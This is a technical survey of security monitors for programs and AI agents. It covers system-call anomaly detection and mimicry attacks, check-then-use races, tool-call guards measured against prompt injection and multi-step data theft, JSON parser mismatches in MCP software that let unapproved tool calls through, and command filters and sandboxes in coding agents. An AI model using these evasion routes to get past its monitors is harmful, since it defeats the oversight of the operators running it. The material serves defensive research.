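An ordinary program cannot open a file or send data over a network by itself. It has to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Like a tool call, a system call has a name and usually some arguments. For example, `open` takes a file name. An attacker who takes over a program still needs system calls to do most kinds of damage, so monitoring them is a natural way to look for an attack.

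Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed learning which short sequences of system calls are normal for a program and treating any others as suspicious. They recorded a program's calls during normal use. For each call, they noted which calls came one place later, two places later, and so on. Suppose a program normally calls `open`, `read`, `write` and `close`, and the monitor looks two places ahead. It then learns this table:

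```
Call     One place later   Two places later
open     read              write
read     write             close
write    close             -
```

If the program later calls `open`, `read`, `open` and `close`, three of the five pairs are not in the table: `open` directly after `read`, `open` two places after another `open`, and `close` directly after `open`. The monitor flags these pairs without a signature, so it can detect attacks that nobody has described yet.

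The main tests used sendmail, a mail program that ran with full control of the machine. Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 artificial messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. The database of normal behavior needed only about 1,500 entries when it stored sequences of six calls. The small size was encouraging because attacks would not be distinguishable from normal behavior if normal use produced nearly every possible sequence.

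Forrest and colleagues then traced four successful attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program. Between 0.3% and 4.2% of the sequences in these traces were abnormal. But a harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, produced 1.8% abnormal sequences. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack with the fewest abnormal sequences would therefore have raised an alarm for the fault too. They had built the database from artificial messages, adding every new pattern as it appeared, so the tests didn't show how many false alarms a busy mail server would cause.

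The method ignored the arguments of system calls. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss attacks that used only normal sequences, such as an intruder logging in to someone else's account.

### Attacks that imitate normal behavior

In a mimicry attack, the attacker's actions match sequences that the monitor accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, built one against pH, a monitor that used Forrest's method and slowed down programs that behaved abnormally. They trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected a known attack on that server.

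They then wrote a program to search for a disguised version of the attack. It compared the set of all sequences that pH would accept with the set of those that contained the attack's steps in order. The second set allowed extra calls between the steps, as long as these didn't affect the outcome. Any sequence in both sets would carry out the attack without raising an alarm.

At first, no sequence could carry out the attack without a mismatch, because three of the attack's calls never appeared in normal use. Wagner and Soto replaced those steps with others that did similar harm, and after a few hours they found a sequence with no mismatches. It had more than 130 calls, of which eight carried out the attack and the rest were padding.

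They gave the disguised attack sequence to a stricter checker trained on the same kind of data, and the checker accepted it, but they never ran the attack against a live server. They also tested only one attack, one server program and one monitor, and assumed that the attacker knew roughly what the monitor had learned. The result shows that such attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how common or practical they were.

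The monitor identified every call correctly, but its rules permitted the sequence, so the failure was in the policy. An attacker can evade a monitor that judges only the order of actions whenever some permitted order is harmful. An administrator who allows more sequences to reduce false alarms may also allow more harmful ones.

Wagner and Soto advised designers to keep the database of normal behavior as small and precise as possible and to check the arguments of system calls as well as their names. A monitor that ignores arguments cannot distinguish a program that opens a shared library to read it from one that opens the password file to change it.

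### Arguments that change after approval

Checking arguments introduces another problem, because an argument may change between the time the monitor reads it and the time the kernel does. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes this and other mistakes made during the development of Janus, a tool that restricted what a program could do. The paper compares Janus to a firewall between an application and the operating system.

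When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the location in memory where the file's name is stored. If two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) share that memory, one can change the name while the other waits for approval to open the file.

```
1. Thread A asks to open the file named at a location in memory.
2. Janus reads "notes.txt" at that location and approves the call.
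3. Thread B replaces the name with "private.txt".
4. The kernel reads the location and opens private.txt.
```

Janus's rule was correct, but Janus applied it to the wrong name. This is a misreading, even though both programs would interpret any given name the same way. They get different results because they read the name at different times.

Sometimes a file name stays the same but comes to refer to a different file. A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another file, and a process can change the link's destination after Janus has checked it. Garfinkel considered three increasingly strict rules about links and found a gap in each.

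Janus also had errors because it kept its own copy of information that the kernel already had. It recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it, but did not account for a system call that could later make a connection's number refer to a different connection. Nobody noticed the error for several years, although experienced Unix programmers had written the code. The developers fixed it by having Janus look up the current type in the kernel, which the passive monitors of 1998 could not do.

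Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) showed how reliable these attacks could be. A wrapper is code that intercepts a system call to check, log or change it. Watson attacked three wrapper systems and exploited the races every time, even though some of the gaps lasted only a few millionths of a second. On a machine with several processors, the attacker's thread could run at the same time as the check. On a machine with one processor, the attacker could make the kernel pause to fetch data from disk.

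One of the systems, GSWTK, came with 23 wrappers for Unix. Watson attacked some of them, inspected the rest, and found that 16 were vulnerable. A sequence monitor based on Forrest's approach was not vulnerable, because it ignored the arguments, which could be changed, and used only the number that identifies each system call. The wrapper and the kernel take that number from the same copy.

Some wrappers read the arguments after the call to log them, and an attacker could change what they recorded. The kernel would run one command while the log showed another, so investigators could not rely on the log.

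### Checking the copy that the kernel will use

Garfinkel's remedy was to copy the arguments into kernel memory before checking them. Janus checked this protected copy and the kernel used it to carry out the call, so the program could no longer affect the call by changing its own memory. The code for copying made up about a quarter of Janus's kernel code, which was under 2,000 lines.

Other developers left the arguments in place and tried to block changes to that area of memory during the call. Watson found ways around some of these protections. The protections could also disrupt legitimate programs that kept unrelated data in the same area.

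A protected copy keeps the text of a file name from changing, but the name can still come to refer to a different file. Watson therefore favored moving the checks into the kernel, next to the operations they control. The kernel can lock an object, check whether the program may use it, and carry out the operation before releasing the lock, so nothing can change the object between the check and the operation. FreeBSD, Mac OS X and Linux had already adopted security frameworks with checks inside the kernel, though not all of them held locks during every check.

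This gave up the main attraction of wrappers, which was that developers could add them without modifying the operating system. The problem also remained for tools that stayed outside these frameworks. Dileo (2021), in *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, described insecure patterns that still came up frequently in audits of Linux monitoring tools.

### The gap between check and use in agents

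A tool-call guard can close part of the gap by handing the executor the same object it checked. But an agent also makes its own checks in separate tool calls. For example, it may check whether a meeting room is free and then book it. The model has to process the first result and write the next request between the two calls, which takes far longer than the gaps Watson exploited. Someone else may book the room in the meantime.

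*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposed three measures for agents: rewriting prompts to make the agent less likely to plan such sequences, monitoring for risky pairs of calls, and replacing a risky pair with one combined tool. Earlier work on system calls inspired the monitoring. A combined tool for the meeting room would check and book it in one operation, without returning to the model in between.

According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three measures together reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. The same review describes a later study that found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents. It occurs there because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

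A tool that combines a check with an action should work best when one service controls both, as a room-booking system does. If they involve different services, those services may be unable to lock each other's data.

### Learning permitted sequences of tool calls

A guard that examines each call separately can miss harm spread over several calls, even if nothing changes between check and use. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, describes how an attacker can combine individually harmless tool calls into a task that the agent would refuse if asked directly. Reading a customer record and sending an email may both be routine, but together they can leak the record.

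*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applied Forrest's idea to agents' tool calls. Its system, Praetor, compiles records of an agent's normal tool calls into a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. Each state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it. A gateway tracks the agent's state and blocks any call that has no permitted transition.

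Consider an agent that handles messages about late parcels. It reads a ticket, writes a summary, and emails the summary to the delivery team. If every recorded run followed this order, the automaton would permit the following:

| Calls so far | Permitted next call |
|---|---|
| None | `read_ticket` |
| `read_ticket` | `write_summary` |
| `read_ticket`, `write_summary` | `send_email` |
| All three | None |

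If the agent tries to send an email immediately after reading a ticket, the gateway blocks the call and stays in the same state. The agent can then write the summary and continue as usual.

Praetor also checks the arguments for each transition. A number must fall within the recorded range, widened slightly, and a value from a fixed set must match one in the records. An embedding model turns free text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and this list must be close enough to the average for the recorded texts. Arguments that the operator marks as sensitive must match a recorded value exactly. If the recipient's address is marked as sensitive, the agent in the example can email only the delivery team.

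Praetor deletes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions to avoid learning from rare events. Applied literally, this rule would also delete the last step of the parcel workflow, because nothing follows it, and then the steps before it. The working version presumably treats final steps differently.

### How Praetor compared with a stateless scanner

Dang took the attacks from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), which covers several kinds of attack on agents in different roles. The comparison system was Aegis, which scans tool calls before they run (Yuan, Su and Zhao, *AEGIS*, 2026). Aegis keeps some statistics about past activity but doesn't track the order of calls within a session.

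The main results cover three structured roles: customer service, operating system tasks and database administration. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded out of 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack in each role.

| Kind of attack | No filter | Aegis | Praetor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 86.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 78.1 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Data theft in several steps | 89.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
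| Tool poisoning | 68.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 79.0 | 12.8 | 2.2 |

Multi-step data theft accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the two averages. Praetor did no better than Aegis against direct injection. Using both systems together reduced the average to 0.8%.

Dang also built 200 attacks that began with three normal steps and ended with a harmful one. Aegis let 75% of them through, and Praetor let none through. This result is weaker evidence for Praetor because Dang designed the attacks to expose the weakness of checking each call separately.

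Part of Praetor's success came from a simple allowlist of tools. In the customer service role, it blocked 42% of the data theft attempts because the agent never used the final tool in normal operation. The other 58% used a familiar tool at the wrong point in the sequence. In the other two structured roles, which had more tools, the order of calls accounted for 72% and 85% of the blocks.

Attacks succeeded more often against less predictable agents, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, which raised the average over all five roles to 5.6%. An agent that does something different in each session produces many normal sequences, so the automaton has to permit more sequences.

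### False alarms and changing tools

Praetor caused 2 of 100 legitimate test tasks to fail. With 5,000 recorded runs instead of 500, the failure rate fell to 0.2%. But when Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools without updating the automaton, 24% of legitimate tasks failed. Updating it with 350 sequences that people had approved reduced this to 3.8%, and was estimated to take almost nine hours of work.

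*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that Praetor's legitimate runs came from ToolBench, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, while its attacks came from elsewhere. Some of the attacks may therefore have been easy to block because their tools or wording were unfamiliar, and the 2% failure rate doesn't show how Praetor would treat legitimate tasks from the attack benchmark. The paper also notes that the test with replaced tools used only legitimate traffic, so it doesn't show whether attacks became more successful after the change.

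### What the automaton cannot judge

Suppose the parcel agent includes another customer's home address in its summary, by mistake or because of planted text. It has still read a ticket, written a summary and emailed the delivery team, and most of the summary is about a late parcel. Praetor has no rule about whose address belongs in the summary. Like the 1996 monitor, it compares actions with past behavior and does not check their purpose.

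Praetor's argument checks make imitation harder than it was for Wagner and Soto. Dang generated 1,000 attempts at data theft by joining attack steps to normal ones. Only 14 followed a permitted order, and the argument checks stopped all of them. With so few cases, the true share that would get past those checks could be as high as 23%. An attacker who knew 90% of the recorded runs succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, and one who could test 100 calls against the gateway succeeded in 1.2%.

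The check on free text was the weakest part. When Dang replaced words with synonyms, 18% of 500 altered texts passed. A text can be close in meaning to normal ones and still have a different effect when a tool uses it. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments reduced the rate to 0.4%, but only if the operator had listed every such argument. Exact matching also suits email addresses and file paths much better than summaries, which should differ every time.

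The recorded runs must also be free of attacks. If someone manipulates the agent while Praetor is learning, the automaton may include harmful sequences as normal. Dang therefore recommends recording the runs in an isolated environment with prepared requests. Like Forrest's artificial mail, prepared requests may leave out things that real users do.

Praetor does not check what the tools return either. In the main dataset of *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), 81.9% of the attacks altered both the arguments and the results of tool calls. A false result could lead the agent to make a normal-looking call for the wrong reason.

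An automaton can use results if its rules refer to them. *Sapien* (2026) compiles its automaton from a policy instead of past runs, and it records completed calls so that its rules can refer to them later. A policy for the parcel agent could require that any email to a customer go to the address in the ticket the agent has just read. Praetor's exact matching could not express this rule, because the correct address changes with every ticket. However, Sapien can enforce such a rule only if someone has thought of it and written it into the policy.

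Other monitors use a model to score a sequence for signs of malice instead of looking up permitted transitions. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists several, along with StepShield, a test that measures how early a monitor detects harm. Praetor checks each call before it runs, but it can't stop the agent when every step is permitted.

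## The 2026 advisories on JSON parsing in tool-call software

A guard such as Praetor is reliable only if the tool server reads each call the same way the guard did. In 2026, three security advisories described MCP software that did not meet this condition. Two concern the MCP Go SDK, a kit for building MCP clients and servers in the programming language Go. The third concerns Envoy AI Gateway, a program that routes agents' requests to tool servers.

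### What the JSON standard leaves open

JSON has a short grammar, but a message can follow it and still have more than one meaning. The current standard, RFC 8259, which Bray (2017) edited under the title *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, says that the names within an object should be unique. This is a recommendation, so the following order is valid JSON:

```json
{"drink": "tea", "drink": "coffee"}
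```

Bray describes software's behavior as "unpredictable" when it receives an object with a repeated name. Many parsers report only the last value, some report an error, and others report both values. A second specification of JSON, ECMA-404, neither requires nor recommends unique names. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records a complaint about this mismatch and Andy Newton's rejection of it the next day.

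Parsers can also disagree about numbers, because the standard lets each parser limit the range and precision it accepts. Many programs store numbers in a format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion. Above that, one program may read an order number as 9007199254740993 and another as 9007199254740992. The standard also lets parsers set their own limits on length and nesting, and accept text that breaks the grammar. JSON lets a sender write any character as a numeric code, so a filter that searches the raw text can miss a blocked word, just as a firewall can if it doesn't decode web addresses.

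### The CouchDB flaw of 2017

CouchDB, a database that stores JSON documents, had two JSON parsers, one in Erlang and one in JavaScript, which kept different values when a name appeared twice. Apache CouchDB (2017) disclosed that this let ordinary users make themselves administrators.

CouchDB stores each user's account as a document that includes the user's roles, and users may not assign roles to themselves. If a document listed roles twice, the database checked one copy when deciding whether to accept the document and later used the other to determine what the user could do. The project rated the flaw critical. It affected every version until the developers fixed it in 1.7.1 and 2.1.1.

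The project fixed the mismatch by making the Erlang parser keep the last value of a repeated name, as the JavaScript parser did. It could do this because it controlled both parsers. The database still accepted documents with repeated names, so a separate filter in front of it could keep the first value while the database used the last. Rejecting those documents would have protected such filters too, but it might have broken clients that sent them by accident.

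### Letter case in the MCP Go SDK

MCP messages use the JSON-RPC 2.0 format, which specifies that field names are case-sensitive. The MCP Go SDK parsed messages with Go's standard JSON package, which ignores case when matching names to the fields a program expects. The package also treats two unusual Unicode characters as the letters s and k.

A proxy that looked for exact names could overlook a field that the SDK accepted despite different capitalization, according to OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026). The MCP SDKs for TypeScript and Python would have rejected the same message. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported the flaw, and the US vulnerability database published its entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, on February 25, 2026. OSV lists releases 0.1.0 to 1.3.0 as affected. Version 1.3.1 replaced the parser with a case-sensitive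 one from the segmentio/encoding library.

GitHub scored the flaw 7.0 out of 10 (high) under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while GitLab's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) gives 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1. Version 4.0 scores harm to the flawed software separately from harm to other systems. GitHub rated the harm to the SDK itself as none and the harm to the systems around it as high, which suits a flaw that matters mainly when another program has checked the same message. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896* includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no exploitation, but CISA made it only a day after publication.

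The SDK broke a written rule, so this was a bug that its developers could fix without knowing which proxies their users had. Go's developers had also warned about this kind of problem in June 2025, when Shoemaker (2025) added a section on mismatches between parsers to the documentation of *encoding/json*, Go's standard JSON package. That September, the Go project presented an experimental replacement that rejects repeated names by default, and cited the CouchDB flaw as a reason. According to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, the old package still permits repeated names, so existing programs don't become stricter until their developers switch.

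### A correction to the new parser

The SDK's new parser was also flawed. It distinguished upper and lower case in field names but ignored a null character at the end. If a message contained the same name with and without the null character, the later value replaced the earlier one, whereas a proxy that compared names exactly would read two separate fields.

OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026) followed on March 19, three weeks after the first advisory, and again credits Lacerenza. The new flaw scored 8.2, compared with 7.0 for the original on the same scale. The library's developers fixed the parser in version 0.5.4, and the fix reached the SDK in version 1.4.1.

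Both fixes changed which names the parser treats as equal. Rejecting any message in which two names matched the same field would also have prevented the second flaw from replacing a value, even if nobody had anticipated the null character. That rule would not have been enough for the first flaw, because a single field name in the wrong case could already mislead a proxy.

### A gateway that rewrote messages after the check

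Envoy AI Gateway parsed MCP messages with the Go SDK and another JSON library that ignored case by default. The advisory, which GCVE reproduces as *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026), describes a setup in which a separate proxy checks each tool call before the gateway forwards it to a tool server.

If a message had a second field whose name differed only in case, the gateway could take the value from that field. It then wrote a new message with that value under the correct name, so the tool server received a valid, unambiguous request for a tool the proxy had not approved. In Doyensec's demonstration, the proxy's log recorded an approved call to a harmless tool while the server ran a restricted one. Requests for prompts and other resources had the same problem.

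Envoy's gateway normalized messages in the wrong place, after the check, whereas the 2001 traffic normalizer rewrote packets before the monitor read them. A strict parser on the tool server would not have helped, because the gateway had already removed every sign of the ambiguity.

Doyensec recommended matching names exactly and rejecting unknown fields in the parts of a message reserved for the protocol. It also recommended that the gateway not rewrite messages unnecessarily, and that any necessary rewriting preserve all information. Since the second JSON library also ignored case, updating the SDK alone probably would not have been enough.

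The table summarizes the three advisories.

| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Go SDK, letter case | February 25 | 0.1.0 to 1.3.0 | 1.3.1 | 7.0 (version 4.0) |
| MCP Go SDK, null characters | March 19 | 1.3.1 to 1.4.0 | 1.4.1 | 8.2 (version 4.0) |
| Envoy AI Gateway | May 19 | All before 0.6.0 | 0.6.0 | 3.7 (version 3.1) |

GitLab gave the Envoy flaw its low score, while GitHub rates it as moderate. GitLab assumed that an attack is difficult and does limited damage to data. But for a site that relies on a proxy in front of the gateway, the damage would depend on what the restricted tools can do.

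### Why validating the schema is not enough

Fixing these flaws one at a time leaves other parser mismatches in place. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that 43 of 55 parser pairs disagreed on some inputs. Parsing each call once, then checking and running that same parsed result, stopped all 7,412 of the paper's test inputs.

Schema validation, a more familiar safeguard, can miss a difference between how the guard and the executor parse a call. The schema lists the tool's fields and the type of value each one takes, and the guard checks only its own parse against it. The guard then forwards the original text, which the executor parses again. If the guard parses a call as a request for tea and the executor parses it as a request for coffee, both results fit a schema that asks for the name of a drink.

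Schemas also leave some choices open. A validator accepts extra fields unless the schema forbids them, so a call can include a field that the tool uses but the guard's rules may not cover. If a call omits an optional field, one program may fill in the schema's default value while another leaves the field empty.

In tests with one guard and one executor, 361 of the 7,412 inputs led to an action the guard had not approved when no defense was in place. About 95% of the inputs therefore failed against this pair even without a defense. Schema validation reduced the number of successful inputs only to 352.

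Other partial measures have similar gaps. Some model providers can force a model's output to fit a schema, but this has no effect on changes a gateway makes later. A guard can parse each call with two parsers and reject it if their results differ, but this works only if one of them interprets the call the same way the executor does. Parsing the call carefully once and then forwarding the original text stopped none of the 361.

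### Parsing a call once

In Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's design, the guard and the executor use the same parsed call. Suppose an agent books a meeting room with a tool whose approved schema has four fields: the date, the room, the number of seats, and whether a projector is needed (false by default). The block below shows the arguments as the model wrote them and as the guard passes them on.

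```
As received   {"room": "Maple", "seats": 8.0, "date": "2026-12-15", "color": "blue"}
As passed on  {"date":"2026-12-15","projector":false,"room":"Maple","seats":8}
```

The guard waits for the complete call, then parses the text into an object in memory. If an argument contains JSON text, the guard parses that too, because a later program would otherwise parse it separately. It then keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in defaults for any that are missing. In the example, this removes the color, which isn't in the schema, and adds the projector setting.

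Next, the guard applies its policy to this object. It might check that the user may book the Maple room and that the room has eight seats. If the executor is part of the same program, the guard passes the object to it directly, and the executor doesn't have to parse the call again.

If the executor is a separate program, the guard has to turn the object back into text that can be parsed in only one way. It can follow *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, which forbids repeated names, sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them, and fixes one way of writing each number and character. The rule for numbers is why 8.0 becomes 8 in the example.

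The guard then adds a seal, which is a code calculated from the message, the call's unique ID and a secret key that the guard shares with the executor. If another program on the route changes the message, the seal becomes invalid. The executor checks the seal before parsing anything, runs the call only under that ID, and seals the result in the same way so that nobody can attach it to a different call.

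The design blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls written by commercial models. This is encouraging, but the calls involved only four tools, so the result doesn't show how the design would handle the variety of tools in real use. The tested version also ignored the parts of a schema that offer alternatives and did not check value types. It parsed JSON text inside an argument only if an operator had marked that argument.

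A canonical form standardizes how a value is written but not what it means, so it would not resolve an ambiguous date such as 12/08/2026. JCS also leaves text unchanged, so two words that look identical but use different Unicode characters stay different.

### When the guard and the tool server have different owners

Within one program, parsing once is simple and may save work. It is harder when a company's guard sends calls to a tool server that another company runs. The server's owner has to add code that checks seals, and the two companies have to exchange keys and keep them secret. Anyone who obtains a key can create valid seals. Someone who copies a sealed call could also resend it while it is still valid, unless the server keeps a record of the calls it has already run.

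The seal can also conflict with legitimate changes. Envoy AI Gateway uses a prefix on the tool's name to decide where to send a call, and normally removes the prefix before forwarding the request. If a guard in front of the gateway had sealed the whole request, including the name, the server would reject it once the prefix was removed. The gateway or a guard behind it would have to do the checking and sealing instead. This also fits with Doyensec's advice against rewriting, if programs that only route messages leave them unchanged and any program that checks a message forwards what it checked, as each should.

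The owners must also agree on the schema. If the server's owner adds a required field, a guard that still has the old schema removes that field from each call, and the server rejects the calls until someone approves the new schema. This protects against a server that adds a field to collect private data, but it also interrupts legitimate updates.

The owners may even need to agree on how to send numbers. JCS supports only numbers that fit the common storage format, and Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending longer ones as text. A tool that expects a very long account number as a number would have to accept text instead. JCS is an informational document, not an internet standard, so the owners have no general obligation to support it.

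A company that can't get the server's owner to cooperate can still forward calls in canonical form without a seal. This removes ambiguities from the message it sends, but a later gateway could introduce new ones.

MCP could reduce the need for such agreements. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz want the protocol to require that every set of arguments have only one valid reading. The July 2026 version is a small step in this direction, as it requires servers to compare the request body with the HTTP headers listed in the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

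### Recording the call that ran

A guard usually logs the call it approved. If the executor runs a different call, the log misleads investigators, as the logs of some system call wrappers did when an attacker changed the arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz therefore recommend logging both what the guard approved and what the executor received. In Doyensec's demonstration, comparing the proxy's log with the server's would have revealed the substitution, but only after the tool had run.

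Such records are useful even when there is no attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls, which are requests to run commands on a computer, from production agent sessions. The Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text before they reached the program that ran them. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error about 81% of the time.

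Yang and colleagues also tested diagnosing failures from the record of the agent's session alone. This method attributed 95% of the production failures to the model, although the software between the model and the program had caused more than half. An operator who relied on it might retrain or replace the model when the fault was in a parser. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues recorded what each component received and identified the first one that changed the call.

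## Command filters and sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents read and edit software projects, and run commands to test changes, install packages and save work. A guard and an executor that share one parsed tool call use the same arguments, but in a coding agent one of those arguments is often a shell command, which a third program, the shell, interprets by its own rules. Anthropic's Claude Code controls these commands with permission rules, a sandbox and a model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's Codex combines the same three parts differently.

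### How the shell rewrites a command

A guard for the calendar tool can check each field against a list of calendars and a date format. A shell tool has only one field that matters, and it can hold any text. The tool passes this text to a shell, usually Bash, which rewrites it before running the final command. The shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files. It runs nested commands, inserts their output, and removes the quotation marks that mark word boundaries. Then it starts a program with the resulting words.

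The command below counts the words in some files.

```
As the agent writes it     wc -w $DRAFT notes*.txt
As the program gets it     wc -w report.txt notes-june.txt notes-may.txt
```

A filter cannot determine from the first line which files the program will read, because that depends on the variable and on what is in the folder. It could look up both, but either might change before the shell runs the command, just as file names could change after Janus checked them. The filter would also have to reproduce every rule of Bash exactly, as the passive monitors of 1998 had to imitate each operating system.

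Even a filter that interpreted every command exactly as the shell does would not be enough, because a two-word command to run a project's tests can execute any code those tests contain, including code the agent may have just written.

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the security company Adversa AI, ten tools' filters interpreted commands differently from the shell. The eleventh tool, Continue, evaluated commands in several stages and blocked every bypass tested.

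### Permission rules in Claude Code

A permission rule in Claude Code names a tool and can include a pattern for its arguments. For example, `Bash(npm run test *)` covers shell commands that begin with `npm run test`. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a rule can deny a call, require the user's approval or allow it. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a deny rule overrides any other matching rule. Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rules, so an instruction in the prompt cannot loosen them.

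Claude Code interprets some shell syntax before it applies the rules. If the agent joins several commands with an operator such as `&&`, each command must match a rule separately, so permission to run the tests does not cover a second command added after them. Claude Code also strips a few wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. In PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, it replaces common short names for commands with their full names.

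These steps are a kind of normalization, and they depend on lists that Anthropic has to maintain. The list of wrappers leaves out tools such as `npx` and `docker exec`, which also run other commands. A rule that allows such a tool with any arguments therefore allows almost any command. Anthropic advises users to name both the tool and the inner command in the rule.

Claude Code normally runs read-only commands without asking. But some programs that usually only read also have options that change files or start other programs. Claude Code asks before running one of these programs with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell replaces the wildcard with matching file names, and the program might treat one of those names as such an option.

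Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are "fragile". Its example is a rule that should limit `curl`, a download program, to addresses on GitHub. The rule fails to match equivalent commands that put an option before the address, use a different protocol, store the address in a variable or contain an extra space. A mismatch in an allow rule causes an unnecessary prompt, but a command that a deny rule fails to match may run if a broader allow rule permits it.

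As a more reliable alternative, Anthropic suggests blocking `curl` and similar programs and giving the agent a separate web tool whose rules check the domain. The guard can then check a fixed field instead of free text. But this restricts network access only if the agent has no other way to get online, and the shell can start many other programs that connect to the network.

File rules have a similar gap. A rule against reading a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to shell commands it recognizes, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Lecture slides from UT Austin note more generally that the rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start, and describe deny patterns for commands as guardrails against accidents.

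### How Codex handles complex commands

Codex interprets less of the shell's language. Its rules check whether a command's list of words starts with a given prefix, such as `gh`, `pr`, `view`. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by any of four simple operators. It then checks each command and applies the strictest result.

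If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a nested command or anything else the shell would rewrite, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to the shell. A rule that allows one of the commands inside then has no effect.

This resembles HTTP-Normalizer, which accepted only a simple subset of multipart messages. Codex's parser needs to match the shell's interpretation of only the simplest scripts, which are the easiest to get right. However, a harmless script with one wildcard gets no benefit from the user's existing rules. This matters less in Codex than it would elsewhere, because the rules only determine which commands may run outside the sandbox.

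### What the operating system enforces

A sandbox doesn't have to predict what a command will do, because the kernel checks each file when a program tries to open it. By then, the shell has already replaced every variable and wildcard, so the check applies to the actual file requested. Vercel's protection inside its customers' applications worked on the same principle.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the limits on shell commands in Claude Code. By default, a command can write only to the folder where the user started the agent and its subfolders. It can read the whole computer except certain denied folders. It can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. Claude Code enforces these limits with existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

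Codex is stricter about the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says commands have no network access by default and can write only to the current workspace. Some workspace folders stay read-only, including the ones that hold Codex's settings and the project's version history. Codex turns its sandbox on automatically, whereas Claude Code users have to enable its sandbox themselves.

In both sandboxes, the operating system applies the same limits to a command and its child processes, the programs that the command starts. A package manager such as `npm` may start dozens of programs whose names appear nowhere in the command. If the limits covered only the first program, any command could escape them by starting a second. Claude Code also adds its file rules to the sandbox's limits, so the Python script that could ignore a rule against reading a file can't open that file inside the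 sandbox.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a manipulated agent could read the user's private keys and send them to a stranger. Without file limits, it could change a system file so that another program later runs the attacker's code outside the sandbox, with full network access.

The default settings let commands read most of the computer's files, so the network limit is the main protection for secrets. Users who want more protection can deny access to their whole home folder and then allow only the current project.

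### Approval fatigue

Anthropic argued for the sandbox mainly as a way to reduce what it calls approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked before almost every change or command, and users who see many prompts may stop reading them. Sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure does not measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

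Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates are weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is more telling because it suggests that they read some requests more closely than others.

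Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline supports fatigue as a partial explanation only, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. People working on their own computers might be more careful.

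Frequent prompts also lead users to weaken their own protection. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command that began with the word `python`, a rule that permits any program written in Python.

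### Documented limits of the sandboxes

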